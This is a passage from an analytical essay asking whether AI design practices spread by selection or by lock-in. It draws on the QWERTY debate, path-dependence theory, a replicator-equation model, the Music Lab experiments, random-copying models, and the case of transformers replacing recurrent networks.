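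Dolfsma and Leydesdorff (2009), in *Lock-in & Break-out from Technological Trajectories*, argue that breaking a lock-in requires a third source of selection besides the market and the technology, such as political decisions. For example, a government that restricted exports of the dominant chip would force some developers to find out which designs run well on a different chip. Their study and Arthur's both analyze equations rather than historical cases, and Arthur's payoffs are linear, so a technology's value keeps rising with each additional user. This probably makes lock-in look harder to break than it often is.

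### The dispute over QWERTY

The most famous example of lock-in is the QWERTY keyboard. In David's account, Christopher Sholes, a Milwaukee printer, rearranged the keys of his typewriter by trial and error to stop the metal typebars from jamming. The arms maker E. Remington and Sons took over manufacturing in 1873. Its mechanics moved the R into the top row, which let salesmen quickly type the brand name, TYPE WRITER, from a single row. By the start of the 1880s, the United States probably had no more than about 5,000 QWERTY machines. Rival machines without typebars had no jamming problem, and some used the "Ideal" keyboard, whose ten home-row letters can spell over 70 percent of English words.

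People developed touch typing on Remington's QWERTY keyboard in the late 1880s. David thinks three features of the resulting system locked QWERTY in. The first, which he calls technical interrelatedness, was that a typewriter was worth more to a business if typists already knew its layout. The second was economies of scale, since every new QWERTY machine gave typists more reason to learn QWERTY, which in turn made the machines cheaper to use. The third was that typists could not easily retrain, whereas manufacturers could cheaply rearrange their keys. Manufacturers therefore adapted their machines to the typists, and between 1895 and 1905 the main makers of typewriters without typebars began to offer QWERTY as an option.

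David concluded that competition had standardised the industry on "the wrong system". As evidence, he cited the keyboard that August Dvorak and W. L. Dealey patented in 1932. In US Navy experiments in the 1940s, retraining typists to use it reportedly paid for itself within ten days of full-time work.

The economists Liebowitz and Margolis (1990), in *The Fable of the Keys*, found virtually no evidence that QWERTY is inferior to Dvorak. Their 1996 magazine article in Reason, *Typing Errors*, describes the Navy study, in which fourteen typists practised on Dvorak machines for two hours a day. After 83 hours, their average speed had risen 75 percent, from 32 to 56 words a minute. Eighteen others retrained on QWERTY and improved by 28 percent. But the Navy compared the Dvorak typists' first test with their last, while for the QWERTY typists it compared the average of the first four tests with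 the average of the last four. Because people improve during the first four tests, this raised the QWERTY group's measured starting speed. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that this cut the group's measured gain by almost half, so a fairer figure would be near 50 percent. Dvorak, who owned the patent on his keyboard, was the Navy's top expert on time-and-motion studies and, according to one typing researcher, conducted the experiment.

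The remaining argument is about the cost of switching. An article on the website of the Independent Institute, which published a book by Liebowitz and Margolis, argues that retraining a QWERTY typist costs more than it is worth, so keeping QWERTY is efficient. That argument doesn't apply to people who have never learned to type, since they have nothing to unlearn. David mentions that the Apple IIc computer had a switch that changed its keyboard to Dvorak, which removed most of the hardware cost too. If new typists with such a computer still choose QWERTY, either Dvorak's advantage is small, which would support Liebowitz and Margolis, or they expect to use other people's keyboards, which would support David.

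Kay (2013), in *Lock in, Path Dependence, and the Internationalization of QWERTY*, disputes that the layout was an accident. He finds that QWERTY and its foreign variants, such as the French AZERTY, were highly efficient solutions to the needs and technical problems of their original settings. If he is right, QWERTY first spread by selection, and lock-in could explain its use only after typebars stopped jamming.

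### Three degrees of path dependence

In *Path Dependence, Lock-In, and History*, Liebowitz and Margolis argue that people often defend strong claims about lock-in with evidence for much weaker ones. They distinguish three degrees of path dependence, illustrated here with the competition between the VHS and Beta home video formats.

- First-degree path dependence: an early choice has lasting effects but does no harm. VHS and Beta were equally good, and VHS happened to win.
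- Second-degree path dependence: the choice turns out to be inferior, but nobody could have known this when it mattered, and reversing it now would cost too much. Beta improved later in ways that early buyers could not foresee.
- Third-degree path dependence: people knew, or know now, of a feasible choice that would be better even after its costs, but they do not make it. Most buyers preferred Beta, for instance, but each wrongly thought that the others wanted VHS.

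Only third-degree path dependence is an avoidable inefficiency. The first degree involves no loss. In the second, people may regret the outcome, but they couldn't have chosen better given what they knew at the time, so regret alone isn't evidence that a market or an industry failed.

A hypothetical AI example shows how demanding the third-degree standard is. Ten companies use an old attention design. A new one would save each of them $2 million but requires $5 million of software, which they could share. A company that switches alone loses $3 million. If all ten switch and split the software cost, each gains $1.5 million, for a total of $15 million. If organising the joint switch costs $1 million, staying with the old design is an avoidable inefficiency. If it costs $20 million, Liebowitz and Margolis would call staying efficient, because they treat coordination as a cost like any other.

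Their standard avoids comparing the real world with an impossible one. It also makes inefficiency hard to prove, since anyone defending the existing practice can nearly always claim that some unseen cost explains why nobody has switched. The web page *QWERTY, Lock-In and Path Dependence* describes lock-in without counting coordination costs. It says that staying with the old technology is a Nash equilibrium, because nobody gains by switching alone, but is not Pareto-efficient, because another outcome would make somebody better off and nobody worse off.

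Liebowitz and Margolis also doubt that lock-in to an inferior technology would survive people's attempts to profit from ending it. In an example they take from Arthur, technology A is worth 10 to its first adopter and B only 4, but B gains value faster with adoption. If every user gets the same final payoff, B is better once there are more than 30 users. Adopters who know all the payoffs and expect a large market would choose B from the start. If the adopters do not know the payoffs but an owner of B does, the owner can subsidise early users and recover the money later. Liebowitz and Margolis calculate that with 100 adopters, the owner of B could profitably spend up to 2,090 on subsidies, and the owner of A only 1,450.

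Sony's Betamax video recorder had almost no competition in the American market for nearly two years. VHS arrived there in the summer of 1977 with a longer playing time and was outselling Betamax within months. Betamax's early lead did not protect it against a rival with a feature that buyers wanted.

The argument from ownership is weaker for AI designs that developers publish for anyone to use. The inventor of an open normalisation method, for example, would struggle to recover the cost of subsidising early users from later ones. A chip company can pay engineers to support a new design and earn the money back by selling chips, but it will prefer designs that suit its own products.

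Arthur (1989), in *Competing Technologies, Increasing Returns, and Lock-In by Historical Events*, finds that rational expectations about other people's choices can make lock-in worse. If everybody expects technology A to win, they may all choose it for that reason, even if another technology is better.

David's defence of path dependence does not depend only on keyboards. He wrote in 1985 that the QWERTY story was only an illustration and did not establish how much of the world works this way. His longer reply, *Path dependence, its critics and the quest for 'historical economics'*, argues that the concept's policy implications are subtler than his critics assume and usually quite different. He adds that economists resist the idea because they are themselves locked in by their investment in the theories they already know.

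The critics have some experimental support. Jane Takes On History's *Battle of the Keys* (2021), a blog post, quotes the economists Tanjim Hossain and John Morgan, who tested in the laboratory whether markets stay with an inferior product and found no case in which they did. This is evidence against expecting lock-in everywhere, but a laboratory market is unlikely to reproduce years of investment in chips, software and skills. QWERTY is good evidence that an early standard can last for a century after its original purpose has gone, but poor evidence that the loss is large, so the argument for third-degree path dependence needs better cases.

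### Sources of increasing returns in AI

*Path Dependence*, an encyclopedia article on economic history, gives the example of a railway gauge, which becomes more useful to a railway as more connecting lines adopt it. AI practices can also become more useful as more people adopt them, in at least six ways.

Tuned kernels are the most direct source of lock-in. A kernel is a program that carries out one operation on a chip. A simple attention kernel writes the whole table of scores between tokens to the chip's main memory. For a text of 32,768 tokens, that is about a billion scores per head, or roughly two gigabytes. A tuned kernel works through the table in small blocks that fit in the chip's fastest memory and never stores the whole table. If such a kernel costs $1 million to write and saves each user $50,000 (invented figures), it pays for itself with 20 users. A rival design with three users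 may never get a tuned kernel, so it runs slowly and attracts few new users.

Chip design works more slowly, because a new chip takes years to develop. Designers study the operations that current models use most and devote more of the chip to them. Today's AI chips have special units for multiplying large tables of numbers, so a network design that consists mostly of such multiplications gets faster with each generation of chips. A design that reads data from scattered places in memory benefits less. The computer scientist Sara Hooker uses the term "hardware lottery" for cases in which an idea wins because it suits the available hardware and software.

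Once a software library supports a design, people can load, fine-tune, compress and serve models that use it without writing the code themselves. Qwen3's attention code differs from Llama's by only a few lines, so tools written for Llama needed little change to support it. A very different design needs new code in each tool, and maintainers have more reason to write it if many people ask for it.

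Developers who start from pretrained weights can skip most of the training if they keep the original design. For example, someone who starts from the weights of K2-Horizon's flagship does not have to pay for its pretraining again. Each new open-weight model with a given design adds another starting point. Developers can still change parts of the design by converting some layers afterwards, as Moonshot AI did with Kimi K3.

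Knowledge of how to tune an optimiser accumulates when developers publish the settings that worked. A team that uses AdamW can start from the learning rates and batch sizes of many earlier runs, as the K2 Team did when it began with DeepSeek's batch size. But anyone trying a new optimiser has to search for good settings. If a team reuses AdamW's settings instead, the new optimiser may look worse than it is, and the team then has no reason to publish better ones.

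Engineers trained on a common design are the closest parallel to touch typists. They recognise its typical failures and know which remedies to try. They have good reason to learn these skills because they can use them at many companies, and companies that keep the design can hire them. David noted that employers had little incentive to retrain typists who could then leave for another firm. AI companies likewise have little incentive to retrain engineers, though an engineer can probably learn a new kind of layer faster than a typist can learn a new keyboard.

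These benefits count as increasing returns to adoption only when other developers share them. Private code and unpublished settings make it harder for one company to switch, but they do not make the practice more attractive to anyone else. Most of the six benefits also level off. A kernel cannot run faster than the chip allows, and the fiftieth published learning rate adds much less than the fifth. In Arthur's model, benefits that level off produce lock-in only if they outweigh the preference for a rival before they reach their ceiling, so developers could still adopt a much better practice.

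AI may change how hard it is to adopt an unusual design. Schieferdecker's *When Digitalization Transforms Itself* (2026) describes how software agents increasingly plan, write and test code. If agents can write a good kernel for an unusual design in a day, the lack of an existing kernel matters less. But Schieferdecker also expects new path dependencies as software production comes to rely on AI systems. An agent trained mostly on code for popular designs may well write better code for those designs.

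### Imitation without a growing benefit

People also copy popular practices that gain nothing from popularity. *Fashion, fads and the popularity of choices* (Mercure, 2016) models consumers who have different tastes and learn about products only from their peers. In its film example, if people need between one and three recommendations before they see a film, a film that many people have seen gets more new viewers, although it is no better than before. Fads arise and outcomes are path-dependent, even without increasing returns in the product itself.

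Developers who take a layer count from a well-known model may be doing the same. They know the model, its settings evidently worked, and few managers will blame them for following a success. Such copying can make one layer count very common, much like a colour in the Pólya urn, but a developer who picks a different number loses little. A practice has increasing returns if developers who keep it become worse off as others leave. A developer who kept an abandoned attention design would soon have to write kernels for each new chip without help, whereas a model with an unusual layer count would work as well as before.

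A convincing public test showing that a rival is better could end a fad quickly, because the imitators lacked only that information. Under lock-in, everyone may accept the result and still keep the old practice, because someone would still have to pay for the better design's software.

Lock-in is most likely to preserve practices that many other things depend on. Kernels, chips and stored weights all depend on the basic form of attention, for example. A learning-rate schedule, by contrast, takes a few lines of code to replace, and hardly anything else in the system has to change. If an inferior schedule stays common for years, the reason is more likely to be habit or a lack of good tests than lock-in.

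## How to tell the two accounts apart

Selection and lock-in can act on the same practice at once. A developer may pick an attention design partly because models that use it predict text well and partly because good software exists for it. Telling the two accounts apart therefore means estimating how much each process contributed to a practice's spread.

### One equation for both accounts

In continuous time, the replicator rule makes the share x of practice A change at the rate x(1 − x) times the gap between A's growth rate and B's. Suppose A has an advantage of its own, s, which it would have even if both practices were equally common. Suppose also that popularity adds to the growth rate of either practice, by r times its share. Leaving out whatever the two have in common, A grows at s + r·x and B at r·(1 − x). The gap between them is s + r(2x − 1), which gives

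dx/dt = x(1 − x)[s + r(2x − 1)]

Here t counts generations of models. With r at zero this is plain selection, and A takes over whenever s is positive. With s at zero, whichever practice is more common takes over. When both matter, fitness depends on popularity, and the share stops changing where the bracket equals zero:

x* = (1 − s/r) / 2

This balance is unstable. Just above x*, A gains users, which raises its growth rate further, and just below it A loses them.

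If r = 0.2 and a newcomer is better by s = 0.05, its threshold is (1 − 0.25) / 2, or 37.5 percent. At a share of 45 percent, the bracket is 0.03 and the newcomer grows. At 30 percent, it is −0.03 and the newcomer dies out, although it is the better practice. A practice that is worse by the same amount, with s = −0.05, survives only above 62.5 percent. If a rule kept such a practice in use at 70 percent of companies, the practice would still spread after the rule lapsed, but at 55 percent it would die out.

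If the newcomer's advantage is larger than r, the threshold is negative and the newcomer wins from any starting share. A practice that starts at 1 percent needs s above 0.196 to grow, which is nearly as large as r. Reducing r also lowers the threshold. If better tools halved r to 0.1, the threshold for the newcomer with s = 0.05 would fall from 37.5 to 25 percent.

Popularity can help a product spread without creating a threshold, a starting share below which the better product loses. In Mercure's consumer model, a parameter, here called k, controls how strongly people follow others. For two products that people replace equally often, the odds of choosing A over B are the market odds raised to the power k, times a factor for how much people prefer A. At k = 0, history has no influence. At k = 1, the model becomes a replicator equation. Mercure describes this as increasing returns because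 each adoption makes the next more likely, but the better product still wins from any starting share because popularity only determines how many people have heard of it. A threshold appears when k exceeds 1. With k = 2 and a preference factor of 1.5, it is 40 percent.

### What the equation assumes

The equation covers two practices and assumes that every developer responds to their shares of the whole field. Real developers respond more to what the people around them use. A company that builds all its models with a rare design has its own kernels and experts for it, so the design can survive there even if its overall share is 5 percent.

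The benefit of popularity also rises linearly with current share and can never exceed r, which is why a large enough advantage always wins. In Arthur's model, every past adopter adds value permanently, so the barrier to a rival keeps growing. AI practices probably fall between these cases. Most of the benefits level off, but kernels and chips remain after users leave, so an old practice keeps some of its support as its share declines.

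The equation also leaves out chance, which matters in a small field. If six of 20 developers use a new design, it is below the 37.5 percent threshold, but two lucky conversions would put it above. Developers in the equation don't look ahead, whereas real developers may adopt a design early if they expect it to pass the threshold, and enough of them doing so could push it past. And since all growth in the equation comes from copying, a practice with a share of zero stays there until somebody invents it.

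Treating s and r as constants is the most doubtful simplification. Engineers improve the practices they work with, so a popular practice may become better because more people are improving it. A later measurement would include those improvements in the practice's apparent quality.

### Can a practice be better in itself?

A critic could object that s has no meaning. A network design's speed depends on the chip, the software and the length of the text. Chips and software are part of the selective environment, much as climate is for animals. On this view, a practice that suits them better is fitter, and calling it inferior means comparing it with a rival under conditions that don't exist. Lock-in would then just be selection in an environment that earlier successful practices created.

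It still matters whether the environment would have been the same without the practice, even though the critic is right that no practice is best everywhere. Suppose B had arrived first and won the early users, and everything that did not depend on which came first had stayed the same. Selection explains A's success if A would have taken over anyway, and lock-in explains it if B would have kept its lead. On this counterfactual reading, s covers the conditions that exist whatever developers adopt, and r covers the conditions that adoption creates.

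The hardware lottery then divides into two cases. A design may spread because it suits chips that engineers had developed for computer graphics. That fit is lucky, but it belongs in s because the chips would have existed without the design. If chipmakers later reshape their products around the design, the additional speed belongs in r.

Telling the two accounts apart takes more than one observation. Suppose an established practice has 90 percent of the field, and its growth rate exceeds its rival's by 0.10. The bracket is then s + 0.8r = 0.10. If r is 0.05, s is 0.06, so the established practice has an advantage of its own. If r is 0.2, s is −0.06, and the established practice would lose to its rival at equal shares. Because both cases fit the same data, an observer needs to see the practices at different shares or estimate s by experiment.

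Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022), in *Should attention be all we need?*, point out that testing an alternative to neural networks would be hard, because it would start with less software, know-how and community support. Each decision to continue with the established approach also makes it easier to continue next time. They conclude that the only way to find out whether an alternative would be more effective is to put a similar amount of time and energy into it, which nobody is likely to do for a whole field.

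Their argument gives good reason to think that r is large for neural networks as a group, but no reason to think that any particular alternative has a positive s. Researchers may have neglected some approaches because early results were poor, and equal investment might have confirmed those results.

The counterfactual is also vague in places. Its answer can depend on how far back the swap takes place, because a design that would have lost in 2017 might have won if it had arrived before the chips of 2010. "Equal support" could mean equal spending or equally fast software. If $10 million of engineering makes A twice as fast but B only 1.2 times as fast, equal spending favours A. This seems to be a real property of A that s should include, and giving both designs equally fast software would hide it. For most practices the counterfactual will therefore give a rough judgment, which will be firmer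 for a setting that one team can test in a week than for an entire approach to machine learning.

### Matched comparisons

The closest we can get to measuring s is a matched comparison, in which rival methods get the same data, compute and tuning effort. If a practice spread by selection, it should beat its rivals on something developers care about, such as quality, speed, cost or ease of use. If it only ties or loses on all of these, its popularity must have another source, such as lock-in, imitation or chance.

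The matching is essential because researchers have more reason to tune a new method than the old one they compare it with. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite metric learning, where models learn to place similar items close together. Over a decade, newer methods outcompeted older, simpler ones, but very little of the progress remained after accounting for increased compute. They also mention older image networks that became competitive with transformers after researchers added some of the newer models' engineering. In both examples, an ordinary comparison of published scores would have overstated the newer method's advantage.

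Even a matched comparison usually runs on today's chips and software, which may favour the established practice. Researchers can partly correct for this by reporting both the number of arithmetic operations and the time taken. If a rival practice needs fewer operations for the same result but takes longer, the chips or software are slowing it down. Writing a tuned kernel for the rival would show whether the obstacle was missing software, which belongs in r, or a pattern of memory access that no kernel can fix.

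### How fast developers switch

The two accounts also predict different adoption curves once a better rival appears. In the combined equation, the logarithm of the odds x / (1 − x) changes by s + r(2x − 1) per generation. Under plain selection this rate is constant, so the log-odds plot as a straight line. With increasing returns the line curves upwards. Its slope rises from about s − r when the rival is rare to exactly s when the two practices are equally common, and ends near s + r.

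A practice with s = 0.25 and no increasing returns takes about 18 generations to rise from 1 percent to half of all models, and another 18 to reach 99 percent. With increasing returns of r = 0.2, the first stage takes about 52 generations and the second about 12. If developers rarely use a rival practice for years and then switch to it within a few generations, the pattern suggests increasing returns.

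A delay in switching to a better rival can have causes other than lock-in. Developers may need time to hear about the rival or to trust it, and the rival may improve. A better test is to compare several switches. Selection predicts that developers will switch fastest where the advantage is largest, while lock-in predicts this where least depends on the old practice, even if the gain is small.

New companies provide another check, because they have no private code to throw away. If they choose the rival practice while established companies keep the old one, the established companies are probably keeping it because switching would mean replacing their own code. If new companies also choose the old practice, the explanation must be something that affects all companies, such as public software, the supply of trained engineers or the practice's quality.

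### Rerunning history

Nobody can rerun the history of AI in a different order, but *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (Salganik, Dodds and Watts, 2006) ran the same small music market many times. On the study's website, Music Lab, 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands, rate them and download the ones they liked. Most participants came from a website popular with teenagers.

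The site randomly assigned a fifth of the visitors to an independent group, who saw only the names of the bands and songs. The researchers measured a song's quality, meaning its appeal to people who cannot see what others chose, by its share of this group's downloads. The remaining visitors each entered one of eight separate "worlds", where they also saw how many earlier visitors to that world had downloaded each song. Every song started with zero downloads in every world. The researchers ran two such experiments, with about 700 people per world in each. In the first, each visitor saw the songs in a random order on a grid. In the second, visitors to the eight worlds saw a list with the most downloaded songs at the top.

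In both experiments, downloads were more unequal in all eight worlds than in the independent group. Salganik and colleagues measured unpredictability as the average difference in a song's market share between two worlds. Some difference would arise by chance, but this average was significantly larger than the difference between random halves of the independent group. The ranked list increased both inequality and unpredictability. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

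A download does not make a song better for the next listener, so these results show how far imitation can go without the kind of increasing returns that a shared kernel provides. They may exaggerate how long its effects last. In *Self-Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes*, van de Rijt (2019) split the downloads in each world into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent group's ranking, the measure of quality. The rank correlation with quality rose in 15 of the 16 worlds. In the first experiment, the average correlation rose from about 0.63 to 0.78, almost the 0.79 that independent choices would have produced in a sample of that size. In the second, which used a ranked list, it rose only from 0.57 to 0.66, against a benchmark of 0.75, so the correction was incomplete when the experiment ended.

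Salganik and colleagues thought that more participants would probably not have changed their results, because inequality and unpredictability had become fairly stable. But they counted all downloads since the start, and such totals respond slowly when recent choices change. The same problem arises when researchers count every model ever built with a practice, while counting only new models shows a change much earlier.

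Van de Rijt also says that lock-in to an inferior option requires the next people to choose it at least as often as earlier people did. Suppose 15 percent of people would choose the inferior option independently, but by chance 95 percent of the early choosers picked it. If later people weigh their own preference and the crowd's equally, 55 percent of them choose it. Once there are as many later choosers as early ones, the overall share is 75 percent, the next people choose it 45 percent of the time, and its share keeps falling. Giving the crowd a weight of 90 percent would slow this decline but not stop it, because a weighted average of 15 percent and any higher share is below that higher share. In the combined equation, this condition means that x must be at least x*.

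Most evidence on imitation does not meet this condition. In Solomon Asch's experiments of the 1950s, people who judged the length of lines after hearing everyone else give the same wrong answer were wrong 37 percent of the time. One dissenter in the group reduced this to 9 percent. In a laboratory game about guessing which urn a ball came from, people who saw 90 percent of earlier players guess wrong made the same mistake 77 percent of the time. In a longer experiment, Van de Rijt gave the inferior option a false initial lead in seven choices between pairs of pictures, texts or pieces of music. The better option ended up dominant every time.

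Salganik and Watts (2008) tested order more directly in *Leading the Herd Astray*, with 12,207 participants. After a starting period, they inverted the popularity ranking in two of the worlds, so the most downloaded song appeared last with the lowest count. According to the abstract, the false popularity of most songs became real over time, but the inversion did not sustain itself across the whole market. Van de Rijt examined the 20 pairs of swapped songs in which the worse song had gained the better song's count. In every pair, the better song was recovering when the experiment stopped.

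Position on the page accounts for part of these effects. A later analysis of Music Lab, described by MIT News, suggests that the order of the songs may have contributed as much to unpredictability as the download counts. Position cannot explain everything, because the first experiment showed the songs in random order and its worlds still diverged more than chance would predict. Default settings in AI software may work like the top of the list, because a busy developer sees and tries them first.

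Van de Rijt explicitly excludes cases in which technologies become more useful as others adopt them. His results are therefore evidence against explaining a long-lived, inferior AI practice by imitation alone, but they don't settle whether shared software, chips and pretrained weights can keep such a practice in use.

For AI, researchers have to look for temporary shocks, or for accidents unrelated to a practice's merits that gave it an early lead. If a chip shortage forces developers to use another design for two years, selection predicts that they will return once the shortage ends, provided the old design is still better, whereas lock-in predicts that many will stay if the substitute passed its threshold in the meantime. Inventions during the shortage complicate the test. Mercure uses "strong path-dependence" for cases where a new product appears while a policy is in force, so that removing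 the policy does not restore the old market.

### Independent rediscovery

When groups that cannot copy each other adopt the same practice, its properties are probably part of the reason. If three groups each pick at random from four equally good options, all three will agree only one time in 16. Under lock-in, isolated groups should often settle on different practices, each with its own supporting tools.

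The Music Lab experiments show both patterns. Van de Rijt reports that the same song was the most popular in every world but one. If winners were random, any two worlds would have the same winner only one time in 48. In the exception, a world in the second experiment, a song that was not especially popular elsewhere beat it in both halves.

AI developers are rarely as isolated as these worlds. They read the same papers, hire from the same universities and buy similar chips, so two companies that announce the same idea in the same month may both have taken it from a third. Agreement is stronger evidence of selection if the companies started from different designs or used different hardware. Even then, it shows only that the practice suited conditions they had in common.

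### Random copying as a baseline

Researchers should check whether chance could have made a practice popular before they attribute its popularity to quality or lock-in. *Random drift and culture change* (Bentley, Hahn and Shennan, 2004) adds innovation to the Wright-Fisher process of random copying, so that each of N individuals introduces a new variant with probability μ. At equilibrium, the chance that two randomly chosen individuals have the same variant is 1 / (1 + 2Nμ).

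If developers build 50 models per generation and 4 percent of them introduce a new design, 2Nμ is 4, and under random copying two models should share a design 20 percent of the time. An observed figure of 90 percent would fit random copying only if about one model in 900 introduced a new design. So a researcher who knows how often developers try new designs can tell whether one design is more dominant than random copying would likely make it.

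Bentley and colleagues tested the random-copying model on American first names. In the 1990 census, the distribution of names closely followed a power law, with a few names thousands of times more common than most. Under the model, a faster supply of new names makes the distribution steeper. The census listed 4,275 women's names and 1,219 men's, and from this ratio the researchers predicted that the slopes for girls' and boys' names would differ by 0.13. For names given in each decade, they differed by 0.14. Random copying also fits the decorations on pottery from early farming settlements in Germany.

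Patents fit the model less well. Fewer patents receive zero or one citation than the model predicts, and the slope for frequently cited patents is too steep for the researchers to reproduce in simulation. They suggest that rules requiring applicants to cite relevant patents may be responsible. This kind of misfit is useful for studying AI because it shows where something other than copying affects what spreads. *Random drift and large shifts in popularity of dog breeds* (Herzog, Bentley and Hahn, 2004) uses the model in the same way. Random drift explains most of 50 years of changes in the popularity of American dog breeds, but not the large shifts in a few breeds.

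A good fit to the random-copying model is weak evidence that quality made no difference. Bentley and colleagues warn that selection often looks like random copying when the favoured variant keeps changing with the environment. In AI, one design might be best for the short texts used one year and another for the long texts used the next. The model also assumes only that the existing variants are equally good. Developers may have rejected far worse ones before they could appear in the data.

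Changes over time are more informative than a single distribution. *Regular rates of popular culture change reflect random copying* (Bentley, Lipo and colleagues, 2007) extends the model to turnover, the rate at which new items replace old ones among the most popular. Random copying predicts steady turnover. Under lock-in, turnover should nearly stop even while developers keep inventing alternatives. Under selection, it should come in bursts when a clearly better practice appears or conditions change. A researcher can also follow all the practices introduced in one year. Under random copying, their average share should stay about the same while the differences between them grow. Under selection, the practices that did better in matched comparisons should gain share more often than the others.

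### Which practices should survive

Lock-in and selection predict the same outcome for many practices. Under either account, a much better newcomer wins, and a poor setting that anyone can change in an afternoon is unlikely to last. The predictions differ for common practices with a slightly better rival, slightly better newcomers that need new software, and costly procedures that most companies already use. Evidence from these three groups is the most useful for deciding between the two accounts.

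| Kind of practice | What selection predicts | What lock-in predicts |
|---|---|---|
| Common, slightly worse than a rival, with much software or hardware built around it | Declines as developers learn of the rival | Survives |
| Common, slightly worse than a rival, easy to replace | Declines | Declines, perhaps after a delay from habit |
| New, slightly better, needs new software | Spreads | Dies out unless something lifts it above the threshold |
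| New, better by more than r | Spreads | Spreads, slowly at first |
| Costly to its user, already used by most companies and built into shared tools | Declines | Survives if its share is above the threshold |
| Costly to its user, rare | Disappears | Disappears |
| As good as its rivals, with nothing built around it | Drifts | Drifts |

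## Why the transformer replaced recurrent networks

Recurrent neural networks, which read a text one token at a time, were the usual design for language when *Attention Is All You Need* (2017) introduced the transformer. The paper describes recurrent networks as firmly established, and developers already had the software, published settings and experience to use them. Lock-in should have protected recurrent networks, so it cannot explain how the transformer got its start, though it may explain why developers have kept the transformer since.

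The combined equation implies that a newcomer with almost no users spreads only if its own advantage is about as large as the benefit of popularity. That benefit was probably modest here. *Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026) recounts that researchers had already added attention to recurrent networks to help them remember earlier words. The transformer kept the attention and dropped the recurrence. It ran on the same chips and in the same software libraries, so adopters could keep most of what they had.

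### Serial and parallel training

A recurrent network summarises the text so far in a list of numbers called the hidden state. At each token it computes a new state:

h_t = f(h_{t−1}, e_t)

Here e_t is the list of numbers for token t, h_{t−1} is the state after the previous token, and f multiplies both by weights and applies a nonlinear function. The network can prepare every e_t at the same time, but it must compute h_1 before h_2, and h_2 before h_3. Training also works backwards through this chain, one step at a time, to find how each weight contributed to the errors. Training time therefore grows with the length of the text, however many processors are available.

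*Word Alignment in the Era of Deep Learning* (2022), a tutorial, traces the problem to the nonlinear function. Suppose the state is a single number and f only multiplies and adds, so that h_1 = a·h_0 + e_1 and h_2 = a·h_1 + e_2. Substituting the first into the second gives h_2 = a²·h_0 + a·e_1 + e_2, which a computer can calculate without knowing h_1. It can merge neighbouring steps this way, then merge the results, and so on, processing 1,024 tokens in ten rounds. With a nonlinear function such as tanh, the second state is tanh(a·tanh(a·h_0 + e_1) + e_2), which does not simplify, so the computer has to calculate the inner tanh first.

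Unlike a recurrent layer, a transformer layer can score every pair of positions in a text at once, because its queries, keys and values all come from the layer below. The layers still have to run in order, but their number doesn't depend on the length of the text. During training the whole text is already known, so the model can predict every next token in a single pass. When it generates text, it still has to produce one token at a time, because each new token depends on the one before. But the computation needed to score every pair grows as the square of the text's length. A text of 1,000 tokens has a million pairs of positions, and one of 10,000 tokens has 100 million.

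A graphics processor (GPU) has thousands of small arithmetic units and is fast only when most of them are busy. It also spends time fetching weights from memory. Suppose a layer has a 1,000 by 1,000 table of weights. A recurrent network multiplies this table by the state for one token at a time, so it performs about 2 million operations each time it fetches the million weights. A transformer can multiply the same table by the lists of numbers that represent 1,000 tokens at once, which takes 2 billion operations but still only one fetch.

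Recurrent networks can make full use of a GPU by processing many texts at once, but *Attention Is All You Need* points out that memory limits this when the texts are long. Its translation model reached a new state of the art after as little as twelve hours of training on eight GPUs. Other groups could check a result like that without much computing power, which helps a practice spread by selection.

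### The hardware lottery

Hooker starts from the premise that an idea can succeed only if suitable hardware, software and data all exist. Charles Babbage designed a programmable computer, the analytical engine, in 1837, but had difficulty making precise enough parts. Others rediscovered some of its ideas, such as conditional branching, about a century later.

She also argues that researchers rarely get to choose their hardware. A new chip typically costs $30 million to $80 million and takes two or three years to develop. For decades, general-purpose processors also improved so quickly that a specialised chip was a poor investment. Researchers came to treat hardware as fixed.

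AI researchers often relied on hardware developed for other purposes. Hooker dates the invention of backpropagation, the method of tracing errors back through a network, to 1963 and its combination with deep image networks to 1989. Most of the field took another three decades to accept deep networks as promising, largely because ordinary processors could do few of the necessary multiplications in parallel. Engineers had developed GPUs for video games and film graphics, and researchers began using them for neural networks in the 2000s. In 2012, Google used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognised cats. A paper published a year later reported doing the same task with two processor cores and four GPUs.

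Software had a similar influence. The programming languages LISP and Prolog suited AI based on logical rules, while people working on neural networks had no convenient language until MATLAB appeared in 1992.

Hooker's last premise is that successful ideas shape the next generation of hardware, because a chip pays off only if people will use it for more than about three years. She gives the example of capsule networks, an image-recognition architecture meant to keep better track of how the parts of an object fit together. They run reasonably well on ordinary processors but badly on GPUs and other AI chips. She concludes that an idea's success does not prove it was the best one, and that an idea may fail only because it lacks suitable hardware.

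Her cases are good evidence that unsuitable hardware can delay an idea for decades. They are weaker evidence that hardware can keep an inferior idea dominant permanently, since neural networks did eventually overtake rule-based AI. But any list of historical cases would leave out good ideas that never had suitable hardware.

In the essay *The Giant Hippocampus*, independent researcher Seol (2026) argues that GPUs made the transformer the easiest option and that the field mistook this convenience for a discovery about intelligence. Seol's evidence is mostly that brain regions differ in structure, which cannot show how well recurrent networks would have done on other chips. Comparing transformers and recurrent networks by the number of arithmetic operations instead of training time comes closer to answering that question.

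### How recurrent networks and transformers scale

Before 2017, the standard recurrent design for language was the LSTM (long short-term memory), which uses gates to control what its hidden state keeps and forgets. *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020) compares LSTMs with transformers that have the same number of weights, using the same data and context length. The LSTMs predicted tokens near the start of the context as well as the transformers did, but predicted later tokens less accurately.

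The LSTM's weaker predictions on later tokens suggest a weakness in its design. It could have been tuned less well than the transformer despite equal data and size, but a badly chosen learning rate would probably have hurt its predictions on early tokens too. An LSTM has to compress all the earlier text into a state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can access any earlier token directly.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, measured how much computation each design needs. They trained LSTMs of 1.6 to 20.5 million weights and transformers of 1.6 to 29 million on the same web text. They then fitted this curve to the best results at each level of compute:

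L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

L is the loss, 1.9 is the estimated lowest loss any model could reach on this text, and C is the number of operations used in training. The exponent α determines how quickly the loss above 1.9 shrinks as C grows.

| Design | Exponent α | Fall in remaining loss when compute doubles |
|---|---|---|
| Modern transformer | 0.093 | 6.2% |
| Transformer without four later refinements | 0.089 | 6.0% |
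| LSTM | 0.067 | 4.5% |

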